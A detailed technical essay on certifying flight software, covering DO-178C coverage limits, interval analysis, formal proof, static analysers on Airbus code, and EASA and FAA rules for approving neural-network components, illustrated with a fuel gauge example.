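Full coverage under any of these measures doesn't show that the numbers in the code are correct. Suppose "low" means less than 1,000 kg and the programmer typed 900. Tests at 500 kg and 5,000 kg pass and give full MC/DC, but only a test between 900 and 1,000 kg, such as 999 kg, exposes the mistake.

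Look-up tables widen the gap. A table with 50 heights and 31 pitch angles has 1,550 stored values and 1,470 cells between them, but the same few lines of code interpolate in every cell, so a single test can cover those lines completely. One mistyped value inside the table corrupts the four cells around it, and tests in 20 random cells would miss all four about 95% of the time. DO-178C partly addresses this for tables loaded separately from the program, which it calls parameter data items. Pothon describes objectives for checking such a file against its own requirements, but those requirements specify the values only where applicable, and the check cannot catch a wrong value in the requirements themselves.

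### Bounding a calculation with intervals

Interval arithmetic covers a whole range of inputs in one calculation. Each variable holds the smallest and largest values it can take, and each operation produces the smallest and largest possible results.

Take the step in which the gauge multiplies volume by density. The tank holds 25,000 litres, and the program stores volume in tenths of a litre, from 0 to 250,000. Fuel density ranges from 775 g per litre when warm and light to 880 when cold and heavy, and the program stores it in tenths of a gram per litre, from 7,750 to 8,800. The product is the mass in hundredths of a gram:

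[0, 250,000] × [7,750, 8,800] = [0, 2,200,000,000]

A signed 32-bit integer holds values up to 2,147,483,647, so the multiplication can overflow. For a tank holding 22 tonnes of fuel, the result wraps round to −2,094,967,296 on most processors, and the software calculates a fuel mass of about −21 tonnes. With the densest fuel, overflow occurs only when the tank is more than 97.6% full. Tests with a full tank of ordinary fuel at 800 g per litre or a half-full tank of dense fuel both pass.

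The interval also helps in choosing the repair. Dropping the last digit of the density reduces the largest product to 220 million, which fits easily, but rounding the density to the nearest gram per litre can introduce an error of 0.5 g per litre. For 25,000 litres, that is 12.5 kg, nearly a third of the 40 kg allowance. Dropping the last digit of the volume gives the same largest product, with a rounding error of at most half a litre, or 0.44 kg.

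Simple intervals can also be much too wide because they ignore the links between variables. Suppose a program interpolates between 100 and 200 with (1 − t) × 100 + t × 200, where t is between 0 and 1. The result is always between 100 and 200. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 100] + [0, 200] = [0, 300] because it treats the two occurrences of t as if they could differ. Affine arithmetic avoids this by writing t as 0.5 + 0.5ε, where ε is an unknown between −1 and 1. The sum becomes 150 + 50ε, which gives exactly [100, 200].

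Rounding errors need the same care, because they do not always cancel. Delmas and colleagues describe a single-precision clock that adds 0.1 about 20,000 times. The computer cannot store 0.1 exactly, so it makes the same error on every addition. For long stretches, it also rounds every sum in the same direction. After 2,000 seconds, the clock is wrong by about half a second. Such an error belongs with the fixed errors that engineers add in full in an error budget.

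### Proof in place of some tests

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, lets developers replace some tests with mathematical proof. The analysis must be sound, meaning it never declares a property true when the property could be false. A proof covers every input within its assumptions, so a proof about the gauge's multiplication would have to cover the full tank of dense fuel.

Structural coverage does not apply to a proof, because a proof does not execute the code. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) describes what DO-333 requires instead. Developers show that they have proved each requirement and justified every assumption, such as the range of a sensor. They also show that the requirements specify an output for all input conditions, and that the outputs depend only on the inputs the design intended. Finally, they review the code to find any that serves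 no requirement, because no practical formal tool can find all of it.

Airbus used proof in this way for parts of the software on the A400M, A380 and A350. An engineer wrote each function's low-level requirements as a contract, with a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. For the gauge, the precondition might be a pitch between −5° and 10°, and the postcondition a mass within 40 kg of the tank model. A theorem prover then tried to show that the C code satisfied the contract for every permitted input. These proofs replaced unit tests, which check one function at a time. Airbus still tested the integrated program, including its timing and its interaction with the hardware, and analysed the compiler's output to confirm that the proved properties still held. By 2018 Airbus let engineers choose proof or test for each function, and Brahmi and colleagues estimated that proof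 could verify about 90% of the code.

Dassault-Aviation used formal proof to check the robustness of flight-control software on its Falcon business jets, in units of roughly 50,000 lines. It had previously relied on manual reasoning, because tests of what happens when an internal assertion breaks were costly and inconclusive. Its engineers had a few hundred assertions about the code, about 90% of them limits on a variable's range. They widened the input intervals to include abnormal values and checked that every assertion still held. Interval-based analysis proved about 85% of the assertions, and theorem provers handled the rest. The analysis took one expert about a month to set up and saved about a month of work on each later software release.

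A tool that replaces human checking can miss an error, so developers must qualify it by producing evidence that it works as intended. Pothon explains that they need more evidence if they also use the tool to drop other verification work at Levels A and B. The supplement thus moves part of the verification burden from the flight software to the tool.

### Static analysers on flight software

A static analyser examines a program without running it. Manual checks have struggled to keep up with the size of flight software. According to slides by Cousot (2007), a founder of the theory behind static analysis, the primary flight-control code grew from 130,000 lines on the first A340 to a million on the A380.

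Cousot's group in Paris built Astrée, which looks for run-time errors in C programs, such as overflow, division by zero and reading outside an array. It tracks ranges of values through the whole program, using intervals and more refined shapes. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* reports the first large success, on the Airbus A340 in 2003. The table lists later results from Bertrane, Cousot and colleagues, in *Static Analysis and Verification of Aerospace Software by Abstract Interpretation*, and from Airbus engineers Delmas and Souyris, in *Astrée*.

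| Program | Lines of C | Time | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A340 primary flight control | 132,000 | 1 h 20 min | Proof of no run-time errors | École Normale Supérieure |
| Two families of Airbus control programs | 100,000 to 1 million | 2 to 53 h | No false alarms | Bertrane and colleagues |
| Safety monitor of a European cargo spacecraft, C version | 14,000 | under 1 h | No false alarms | Bertrane and colleagues |
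| An Airbus control program | 200,000 | about 6 h per run | 467 alarms at first, 327 after one new setting | Delmas and Souyris |

A false alarm is a warning about an error that cannot occur. No automatic tool can decide every question about every program, so a sound tool must sometimes raise false alarms. Even one false alarm per 100 operations would leave 1,000 to investigate in a program with 100,000 operations. The zeros in the table took years of work. Developing Astrée and adapting it to the first family of Airbus programs lasted from 2001 to 2003.

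The last row shows how engineers deal with alarms. Delmas and Souyris traced several overflow alarms back to one small routine. Its input lay between about −5,000 and 6,700, but Astrée's range for its output reached more than a million, and after a second use of the routine the range had grown to the largest number the format can hold. The analysis caused this growth, not the routine. Astrée extrapolates ranges so that it can finish analysing a loop, and it was doing so too often. The tool's developers added a setting that made it extrapolate less, which removed every alarm from that routine.

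Airbus investigates every alarm, partly because one can hide another. If Astrée warns that an index into a four-element array could range from 0 to 10, it continues the analysis with only the valid indices, 0 to 3, so it doesn't report later errors that an index of 7 would cause.

A result with no alarms also depends on the input ranges that the user supplies. Bertrane and colleagues warn that Astrée assumes these ranges are correct, so its results hold only while they are. One cautious choice is to use the largest value the hardware register can hold, though this produces more false alarms.

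A program can be free of run-time errors and still be inaccurate, like a gauge that always shows 5 tonnes. Fluctuat, a tool from the French research institute CEA-LIST, bounds a program's rounding error, which is the difference between its floating-point result and the result of the same program in exact arithmetic. It also shows how much individual lines contribute to that error.

Delmas and colleagues tried it on a sine function that interpolates in a table of 361 values, one for every half degree from 0° to 180°. Just below certain angles, such as 540°, rounding made the code subtract one full turn too many. The angle came out slightly beyond −180° instead of just below 180°, so the code tried to read a 362nd table value, which did not exist. They added that value to the table.

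The next run took four hours and bounded the rounding error at 0.0175, far too loose for a table accurate to 0.0001. Sampling the inputs suggested a real error near 10⁻¹⁶, so the analysis seemed too coarse. Splitting the range at the table's grid points let Fluctuat prove a bound of 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ within 97 seconds.

A proved bound on the output can be loose too. For a simple digital filter with inputs between 0 and 1, analysis with Fluctuat proved that the output stays between −5.12 and 6.78 however long the filter runs. When Delmas and colleagues used it to analyze exactly 100 steps, by which time the starting values have almost no effect on the output, the range was −1.09 to 2.76. If a requirement capped the output at 5, the first bound would be too loose to prove compliance, although the filter almost certainly complies.

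As of 2018, Airbus used static analysis for certification credit (formal evidence of compliance) mainly for stack use, worst-case timing and data flow. It ran Astrée on safety-critical control programs before certification and was still transferring Fluctuat to its development teams. The published successes therefore show that the tools can prove such properties on real flight code, but much of the accepted evidence on accuracy still came from tests and human analysis.

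### Why regulators accept a finite set of tests

In hand-written code, a few lines handle a large class of inputs in the same way, and a reviewer can read them. Common programming mistakes, such as a wrong sign, a wrong unit or a missing branch, usually give wrong results for the whole class, so almost any test in that class exposes them. For example, if the program multiplies by density where it should divide, one test with ordinary fuel exposes the mistake.

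The argument fails for errors that affect only a small part of a class, such as the overflow in the nearly full tank, the mistyped table value and the sine function's missing entry. Developers have to find these errors by analysing the source code and its data, and a test report showing full coverage is weak evidence that they have found them.

Holloway and Graydon reconstructed DO-178C's argument as an assurance case, which links evidence step by step to a conclusion, here that the software is acceptably safe. Each link needs a warrant, the reason the evidence supports the conclusion. They found the warrants in DO-178C hard to discern. An engineer can therefore follow the standard and still be unable to explain why MC/DC is enough for Level A. They also found that the argument relies critically on the integrity of the development records, and that its adequacy depends on the specifics of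 each case.

Part of the reason is that, according to Pothon, the committee planned to write a rationale for every objective early on, which would have helped settle debates about the text, but did not finish it in time. The rationale now appears in DO-248C, a companion document that explains the standard and adds no requirements.

A broader criticism is that DO-178C governs the process more than the product. An auditor can confirm that the developers held every review and closed every problem report without learning the largest error the program can make. Formal proof partly addresses this criticism because it examines the code itself. Delmas and Souyris credited it with "product-based assurance". Airbus, however, adopted it because testing and manual analysis could hardly keep up with the growing software at a reasonable cost.

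Defenders can answer that many of the objectives concern the product directly, because developers must test the executable code against its requirements and analyse the source code for overflow and rounding. They can also cite Moy and Ledinot, who wrote in 2013 that no fatalities had been attributed to faulty implementation of software requirements since the 1992 version appeared.

That record is strong but limited evidence. If airliners flew about a billion hours in that period without such an accident, the true rate for all their software together could still be as high as 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, at 95% confidence. Redundant computers, flight testing and alert crews also contributed to the record. The claim also excludes faulty requirements, which Moy and Ledinot report tend to be the source of errors in service. The MCAS code on the 737 MAX, for example, did what its faulty requirements specified.

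The record also comes from programs whose requirements and code people wrote and could read. A reviewer can see that the code treats a class of inputs alike, so one test can represent the whole class. No one can confirm this for a neural network by reading its weights.

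## Finding out whether a learned component can be approved

A neural network in a fuel gauge would run on an ordinary avionics computer, and ordinary code would do its arithmetic. Its developers could therefore meet many of the DO-178C objectives in the usual way. They would have trouble with the objectives that assume a person chose every value in the program for a reason.

### Which DO-178C objectives a network can meet

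Developers can plan the work, control versions and write high-level requirements for a network as they would for any program. A requirement to stay within 40 kg of the tank model makes sense for both a look-up table and a network, and testers can run the executable code against it. Reviewers can read the code, because it consists mainly of loops that multiply and add. Static analysers can check it for overflow and bound its stack use and execution time, which is often easier to bound than in hand-written logic because a simple network performs the same operations for every input.

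Low-level requirements are harder because training produces weights directly from examples, so nobody writes any for reviewers to check and trace to high-level requirements. Cofer (2023), an engineer at the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace, argued in a presentation that neither the weights nor the lines of code represent design choices that anyone can trace to a requirement. A reviewer can confirm that weight 4,217 in the gauge's file is still 0.83, the value set by training, but has no requirement to compare it with.

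A developer can declare the weights to be the low-level requirements. Reviewers still cannot judge the weights, but engineers can then check that the executable code reproduces the trained model. They need this check because they usually train the model on powerful computers, with languages and tools that do not suit avionics. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer warn in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that moving the model to the aircraft's computer can introduce subtle differences. If storing the weights in 8 bits shifts the gauge's output by up to 6 kg, only 34 kg of the 40 kg allowance remains for the trained model's errors.

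Structural coverage has the opposite problem, because it is too easy to achieve. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that one test can reach 100% coverage, since every input passes through every neuron (a single unit of a layer). Almost every line of a network's code is executed, so coverage cannot reveal missing tests and requirements as it does in hand-written code.

Finer coverage metrics do not help much. In a network with 300 neurons that each either pass a value on or output zero, a few dozen tests might show every neuron doing both. But the combination of active neurons determines which formula the network applies to an input, and 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations. Many of these can never occur, but the rest are still far too many to test. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), a case study of a system that reads airport signs from camera images, concluded that no relevant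 coverage metric existed for its network.

DO-178C requires neither low-level requirements nor structural coverage at Level D, which makes that level much easier for a network to meet. *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*, from the TUM Institute of Flight System Dynamics, reports that the team's sign reader met every Level D objective or justified the exception, while gaps remained at Levels A, B and C. The network's precision on independent test images was 99%, so about one detection in a hundred was wrong. A network can therefore comply with Level D and still make frequent mistakes if its requirements allow them.

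A requirement can define the fuel gauge's error exactly, because the tank model gives an answer for any set of readings. No formula defines what an airport sign looks like in fog, so labelled pictures have to stand in for part of the sign reader's requirement. Anyone who judges the evidence has to examine those pictures as critically as a written requirement.

### The rules in December 2026

EASA and the FAA both accept that DO-178C and its companion standards do not fully cover learned components. EASA wrote general guidance before approving any, while the FAA works project by project.

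EASA's main text is its Concept Paper, reissued as Issue 02 in March 2024. EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. The objectives bind a manufacturer only when EASA attaches them to a project. EASA did so in April 2022 through a special condition for small aeroplanes, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), after receiving a proposal to embed a neural network. The condition requires the applicant, the company seeking approval, to meet each applicable objective in the paper's first issue. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, the agency has since worked on updating its special conditions for large aeroplanes.

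Issue 02 applies to a "constituent", meaning one or more learned models together with the conventional code that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs. EASA will initially accept a constituent in an aircraft only under these conditions:

- The model is frozen. EASA does not accept models that continue to learn in service.
- The design assurance level is C or lower if the developers used supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the correct answer. For unsupervised learning, which has no such answers, the ceiling is Level D.
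- The developers do not lower the level of any item inside the constituent.
- A person keeps authority. Issue 02 covers AI Level 1, where the system assists and a person decides and acts, and AI Level 2, where the system may act but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. These AI levels are separate from the design assurance levels.

If the safety team for the fuel gauge concludes that an undetected over-reading could be hazardous, the gauge is Level B, and EASA would not accept a network in it, however accurate. If the network only cross-checks a conventional gauge and sends the crew a message when the two disagree, the safety team may assign Level C or D, and EASA could consider it. EASA could also reject a network that moved a control surface to damp gusts for having too much authority, because no pilot can oversee several movements a second. The applicant would have to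 ask EASA whether being able to switch the function off counts as enough oversight.

EASA has started to turn the guidance into rules. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, dated 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026), proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. The notice covers AI Levels 1 and 2 and systems that learn from data, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September the aviation news site AVweb reported that EASA still had to respond to them.

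The specifications in the notice are generic. EASA told Halldale, the trade magazine publisher behind *Navigating the Runway*, that a second proposal, which it had planned for 2026, would link them to existing aviation regulations. Until that link exists, manufacturers depend on special conditions and on agreements for individual projects.

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper in June and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit logic and knowledge. It also explores AI Level 3, where a person may supervise remotely or not at all. Issue 03 is the last version EASA planned under its current AI roadmap.

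The industry standard is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to write ED-324, which SAE will publish as ARP6983. It is meant to sit between ARP4754B and DO-178C, which would still govern the code. It adds a development cycle for the model, from data collection through training to verification. The committee's slides for an FAA meeting, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), limit the first issue to supervised models that do not adapt in service and that the hazard assessment places at Level C or below.

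SAE's first ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. EUROCAE expects the companion reports, with use cases and supporting information, in mid-2027.

Once the standard is published, EASA and the FAA would each have to recognise it before it became an accepted means of compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins, report that EASA worries the standard will come too late for its rulemaking and wants the text to reflect a wide range of real projects. They say the FAA objects that the draft focuses more on the development process than on evaluating the finished model, which resembles the older criticism of DO-178C.

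The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety contains principles but no detailed certification rules. It separates "learned" AI, which is frozen, from "learning" AI, which changes in service, and initial approvals will cover only learned AI. It favours starting with narrow, low-criticality functions, such as Level D advice to pilots, and using experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights to gain experience. An applicant with a learned component negotiates an issue paper, which records how the FAA and the applicant have agreed to show compliance for a novel feature.

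The FAA has also supported research on an approach called the Overarching Properties. Instead of satisfying a long list of objectives, a developer argues three things: that the stated intended behaviour is what people want, that the product behaves this way in all foreseeable conditions, and that any part of the product not required for the intended behaviour is harmless. The third is hard to argue for a neural network, because no group of weights is clearly unnecessary for the intended behaviour. Researchers have worked through the approach for a runway-alignment function, but it needs more work before a manufacturer could rely on it at the higher levels.

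### What EASA asks about a network's behaviour

EASA's method, learning assurance, is planned work that gives adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. Five of EASA's numbered objectives for this process matter most for how a model behaves. Two others, LM-04 and LM-14, concern the generalisation gap, a difference between average errors.

| Objective | What the applicant must do | Limit on error |
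|---|---|---|
| LM-02 | Set metrics and acceptable levels for the model and its training | Average error and its spread; maximum error only if the applicant chooses it |
| LM-10 | Verify the trained model against its requirements | Whatever the requirements contain |
| LM-11 | Analyse whether training gives similar results when the data or settings change | Neither |
| LM-12 | Verify that small changes of input do not upset the output, over the whole domain | Neither; it concerns the change in output |
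| LM-13 | Verify the model in adverse conditions | Neither; it looks for bad cases without bounding the worst |

Machine-learning engineers use "validation" differently from aviation engineers, who use it to mean checking that the requirements are right. Machine-learning engineers divide their data into a training set for fitting the model, a validation set for choosing between candidate models, and a test set held back for the final check. EASA uses all three terms, so a "validation result" in a learning-assurance record usually isn't about the requirements.

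Under LM-02, the applicant must record decisions such as the type of model and the loss function, the quantity that training reduces. The record must also include acceptable levels for bias, variance, stability and robustness, and the performance expected on each data set. EASA leaves the levels to the applicant because they depend on the use, but it does indicate how to measure bias and variance. Under a related objective, LM-08, bias is the mean of the errors on the training data, and variance is the statistical variance of those errors.

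Both measures can be small even when the maximum error is dangerous. For example, if the training data represent the range exactly, the gauge that over-reads by 3,000 kg in one millionth of its range has a mean error of about 10 kg and a standard deviation of 3 kg. An applicant could set strict limits of 12 kg and 5 kg, and this gauge would meet both.

Under LM-10, the applicant has to verify a maximum error if the requirements allocated to the gauge's constituent include one, such as 40 kg over a stated input range. If they include only an average error, LM-10 doesn't add a maximum. EASA recommends tests based on the requirements, and an analysis to confirm that the test cases cover every requirement. But tests can cover the maximum-error requirement without covering the whole input range. Ten thousand passing tests show only that the error was below 40 kg at the points tested. Reading a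 network doesn't reveal classes of inputs that could each be represented by one test, so the authority has to decide how much more evidence it wants.

LM-11 concerns the training process. Developers replace some of the examples, add noise, introduce labelling errors or start from different random weights, and analyse how much the resulting model changes. No error limit applies, but the comparison can expose a large maximum error. Write f₁ and f₂ for two networks trained from different starting weights, and g for the reference. At any input x,

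|f₁(x) − f₂(x)| ≤ |f₁(x) − g(x)| + |f₂(x) − g(x)|

If the two networks differ by 100 kg at some reading, at least one of them is wrong by 50 kg or more and so breaks the 40 kg limit. An engineer can conclude this without knowing the correct value, which is useful where no reference model exists. Agreement between the networks is much weaker evidence, because both may have learned the same mistake from the same examples.

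LM-12 requires the applicant to verify that the finished model's output stays stable when its inputs fluctuate in flight, for instance through sensor noise, "covering the whole AI/ML constituent ODD" (operational design domain). The limit on how much the output may change has to allow for the change a correct output would show. In a tank with a floor area of 12.5 m², a 2 mm rise in the measured height represents 25 litres, or about 20 kg of fuel, so a correct gauge should change by about 20 kg, and a sensible limit might be 30 kg. An output can meet this limit and still be wrong, because a gauge that always showed 5 tonnes would pass. The gauge that over-reads by a steady 3,000 kg in one region would also pass inside that region, away from its edges.

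Objective LM-12 covers the whole domain, but EASA's anticipated means of compliance consists of verification cases, including normal conditions, singular points, and edge and corner cases. An applicant could therefore reasonably consider a well-chosen set of cases sufficient, while a reviewer could reasonably ask for a bound that holds everywhere. Such a bound limits how far the error can grow between tested inputs, so LM-12 contributes more than LM-11 or LM-13 to an argument about maximum error, although it sets no limit on the error itself.

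For LM-13 the applicant tests difficult conditions inside the domain, such as snow or fog for a camera, and inputs outside it. EASA also wants adversarial cases, which are not called for by the requirements but may disrupt the model. An optimisation program can look for these by searching for the input that produces the worst output. If the search finds a reading where the gauge is wrong by 90 kg, the maximum error is at least 90 kg. But if it finds no error above 35 kg, the maximum may still be larger, unless the program can prove that it has searched the entire range.

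EASA suggests adding the adversarial inputs to the data and training again. Retraining produces a different network, so the earlier evidence about errors and stability does not apply to it. EASA also notes that changing the data or the training may invalidate the test set, because the developers have used its results to alter the model. An applicant may therefore need several independent test sets, which is expensive when each one requires flights.

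EASA expected formal methods to help with LM-13 but in 2024 described them as limited to local evaluations, meaning proofs that cover only the inputs close to a given one. This was a fair description for large image networks, but researchers had already proved properties of small networks, such as those of ACAS Xu, over large regions of the input range.

The FAA's expectations overlap with EASA's. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, FAA staff have told industry that applicants will need to set requirements for six characteristics of the trained model and show that the deployed system meets them: its precision on the modelling data, its behaviour inside and outside the domain, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to input changes, and the completeness of the data. The expected error is a statistical measure, so the FAA list does not require a maximum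 error either. The list also has no counterpart to LM-11. That omission fits the FAA's preference for judging the deployed model over how developers produced it.

An applicant that needs a maximum error for its safety assessment must itself write that limit into the constituent's requirements. A reviewer should check the requirements for that limit and the input range before reading any test results.

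### Approvals so far

The clearest FAA decision concerns a neural network that recommends the best cruising altitude. Collins used this compact network to replace an algorithm that needed a lot of computation. The network is a surrogate model, so it can be compared with the trusted algorithm it replaced. Collins and the FAA deliberately chose a function with low criticality. It is Level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

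Collins submitted a description of the network and its operating conditions, the training data and procedure, and test results against the requirements. The FAA then agreed to a means of compliance in an approved issue paper, which applies to several of its technical standard orders, the minimum standards for types of equipment. The FAA did not relax its requirements even though the network was only a small part of a larger system. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the project demonstrated that such algorithms can be certified through existing processes, but the issue paper only establishes how to show compliance, and they do not report that any aircraft has flown with the network.

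The most advanced project at Level C is a traffic detector from Daedalean, a Swiss company. A neural network detects other aircraft in camera images and alerts the pilot. The aeroplane version is called PilotEye and the helicopter version is called Ailumina Vista. AOPA, the American association of private pilots, reported that PilotEye backs up existing traffic-avoidance systems and detects hazards such as birds, gliders and parachutes. If it misses a glider, the pilot is no worse off than without it, unless the crew has come to rely on it.

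Its expected certification date has moved repeatedly. Daedalean's roadmap set Level C approval for 2023. In June 2025 AIN (2025), an aviation news outlet, reported that the FAA and EASA had completed two of the usual four audits and that approval was due by the end of that year. According to CAPA, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, later spoke of potential certification in early 2026, supported by continuous safety assessment in service. In January 2026 the defence company Destinus (2026) announced that it had bought Daedalean. The announcement describes Daedalean's technologies as "certified" but identifies no certificate, and there appears to have been no public report of an approval by early December 2026.

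The other candidate was runway-overrun alerting, which warns the crew when a landing aircraft may not stop in time. Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* reported that it might be the first AI application EASA approved, ahead of traffic detection. EASA approved such a system for Embraer's E2 airliner in July 2026, but AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) mentions only "predictive algorithms", which could equally describe a conventional calculation of stopping distance. Without evidence that any part of the system was trained, this can't be counted as the approval of a learned function.

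### The ceiling at Level C

EASA says it refuses Levels A and B because there is little operating experience with its learning-assurance guidance, and because nobody yet has a means of compliance fit for the highest levels for several difficult objectives. The committee behind ED-324 describes its limit as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on initial guidance for Levels A and B.

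Most evidence about a network comes from samples, and the amount of testing this requires supports the ceiling. To show with 95% confidence that a dangerous output occurs less than once in 100,000 hours, an applicant needs about 300,000 representative hours without one. Showing that it occurs less than once in a billion hours takes about 3 billion. A large test programme can reach 300,000 hours by combining flights with recorded or simulated data, although the applicant must show that those data are representative. Reaching 3 billion hours is not feasible for a new function.

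Applicants object that the ceiling excludes the functions where they most want to use learning. Daedalean's roadmap included an upgrade to Level B in 2024 so that its landing guidance could control the aircraft directly in an emergency landing. Automatic landing could save lives when a pilot collapses, but it requires a high assurance level because a wrong command near the ground could kill everyone on board.

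The ceiling also does not depend on how much an applicant can prove. The same limit applies to a camera network with a million inputs and to a small surrogate of a finished table, even though engineers may be able to bound the surrogate's error for every input. EASA's argument about missing means of compliance is much weaker for the surrogate. The agency could reply that proving the surrogate is close to the table does not validate the table, and that authorities do not yet have experience with such proofs. But EASA could examine both matters in each project, and a general refusal prevents an applicant from presenting the proof at all.

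EASA also bans lower levels inside a constituent, so an applicant cannot reach a high level there by combining independent parts developed to lower ones, as conventional designers may. *Runway Sign Classifier* uses that method to raise its system from Level D to Level C, with two dissimilar networks checking each other. EASA's caution has some basis, since two networks trained on similar pictures may fail on the same unusual picture, which would make them only partly independent. The text is less clear on whether the ban also covers a conventional monitor placed outside the constituent, so an applicant planning such an architecture should settle this with EASA early.

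Bezzecchi and colleagues also object on commercial grounds. They argue that unless the FAA and EASA accept a common process, manufacturers will have to certify the same function twice, and they expect the cost would probably keep learned components off aircraft. Their employers would bear that cost, so they have a commercial interest in a common process, but the two authorities do currently ask for different evidence.

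EASA intends to revisit its limits once it has experience with the technology. That experience can come only from functions that authorities have approved. The traffic detector that was expected to provide the first such experience at Level C is already about three years behind its developer's original schedule.

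## Defining the input range and showing that it is covered

A maximum error means little without its input range, so applicants have to state the range. A smaller range makes the claim easier to prove, which gives applicants a reason to define it narrowly, but the aircraft may still encounter the conditions they leave out.

### Limits on each input, and clipping

In the simplest case, the range sets a minimum and maximum for each input and includes every combination of values within those limits. With two inputs, the range is a rectangle. Sensors can report values outside the limits, so ordinary code often clips each reading before the network receives it, replacing any out-of-range value with the nearest limit. If the upper limit for pitch is 10° nose-up, a reading of 15° becomes 10°.

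Clipping makes a bound on the output hold for every numerical reading, because the network only receives values inside the rectangle. A bound on the error can still fail for readings outside it. Suppose a simple fuel gauge relies on one probe 2 m behind the centre of a tank with a floor area of 12.5 m². Between 10° and 15° nose-up, the fuel at the probe rises by 2 × (tan 15° − tan 10°) = 0.18 m. At 15°, a program that clips the pitch to 10° treats this rise as extra fuel and over-reads by about 1.8 tonnes.

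Clipping can also disguise a fault. If a broken probe sends 9,999 mm and the limit is 2,000 mm, the network receives a believable reading from a full tank. The code should therefore mark the output invalid whenever it clips a reading by more than a small margin. NaN ("not a number"), the floating-point value for an invalid result, needs its own check because every "greater than" or "less than" comparison with it is false, so simple clipping code lets it through. Robustness tests of conventional code check for the same problems.

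Developers also cap outliers in training data, which EASA lists as one way to treat them, along with keeping or removing them. The aircraft's software then has to cap readings in the same way, or the network will receive values unlike any it was trained on.

### Inputs that depend on each other

A rectangle is a poor description of a fuel tank. In steady flight the fuel surface is flat, so the height at probe i is

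hᵢ = z + aᵢ tan(pitch) + bᵢ tan(roll)

where z is the height at the tank's centre, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the probe's distances from the centre along and across the aircraft. Eight probes give eight inputs, but only three quantities determine them. A reading of 2,000 mm, 0 mm and 2,000 mm from three probes in a row lies inside the rectangle, and no flat surface can produce it.

If the input range includes impossible combinations of readings, the network's largest output may occur at one of them, which makes the bound needlessly pessimistic. The error there is also meaningless, because no true fuel mass corresponds to the readings. Defining the range by the physical states and calculating the readings from them avoids both problems. For example, in *Verifying Inverse Model Neural Networks* (2022), an optimiser varied roll and pitch to find a neural fuel gauge's largest error at each fuel level.

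Because of sensor noise, the probe readings may not fit a flat fuel surface exactly. If each probe can be wrong by 2 mm, the input range has to include the readings for every tank state with each probe off by up to 2 mm in either direction. When all eight probes read 2 mm high, the readings match those of a tank with 20 kg more fuel, so no program can distinguish the two cases. Engineers should compare the network with the tank model on the same noisy readings, because the error budget already includes probe error and comparing the network with the true mass would count it twice. They also need a rule for readings that fit no flat surface exactly, such as using the closest surface.

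When a dependency has no formula, such as the way landing speed varies with weather, engineers can try to derive the range from recorded data. Drawing the tightest convex shape around the data points can enclose conditions outside the true range, as Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) warn in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*. For example, if a control-surface limit is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, falling from 8° at 150 knots to 2° at 300 knots, a straight line between those two points passes through 5° at 225 knots, where the real limit is 3.6°.

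Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), instead surround each data point with a bell-shaped function that falls from 1 towards 0 with distance. They combine the functions into a score between 0 and 1, and a condition belongs to the range if its score reaches a threshold. If a point known to lie outside the range reaches the threshold, the program shrinks the function that contributes most to its score and repeats this until the point falls below the threshold. The method can follow curved boundaries, but a range drawn around the data will always look well covered by those data, and it leaves out any condition that nobody recorded.

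### Images

A camera with a million pixels also has a rectangular input range, but it contains every picture the camera could produce, and nearly all of them look like static. No formula defines the useful part, such as images of runways seen from the approach path in daylight.

EASA expects applicants to describe such domains partly in words, for example by weather or time of year, and to have experts review the description. It accepts that checking only simple quantities such as brightness may not be enough, and that nobody can list every possible background. One option it gives is a function that estimates how likely a set of pictures is to come from the domain. If that function is trained, it needs its own evidence. Christensen and colleagues excluded neural detectors from their work because such a detector would need another domain.

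An applicant can set ranges for distance, sun angle and visibility in runway images, but two images with identical values can differ in ways that none of these parameters captures, such as a snowplough parked beside the runway. No one can therefore currently support a claim about the maximum error over "all valid images". An applicant can make narrower claims about small changes to particular images, or about every image that a stated simulator can generate.

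### EASA's two domains

EASA uses "operational domain" for the conditions of the whole system and "operational design domain" for those of the learned constituent. The applicant traces the constituent's parameters to the system's where they correspond, and adds any that matter only to the model, such as camera blur. The constituent's ranges can be narrower than the system's, for example if a model performs badly in heavy rain, but something else must then handle those conditions. Occasionally they are wider, because training slightly beyond a limit can improve the model's performance near that limit. The range of one parameter may also depend on the value of another.

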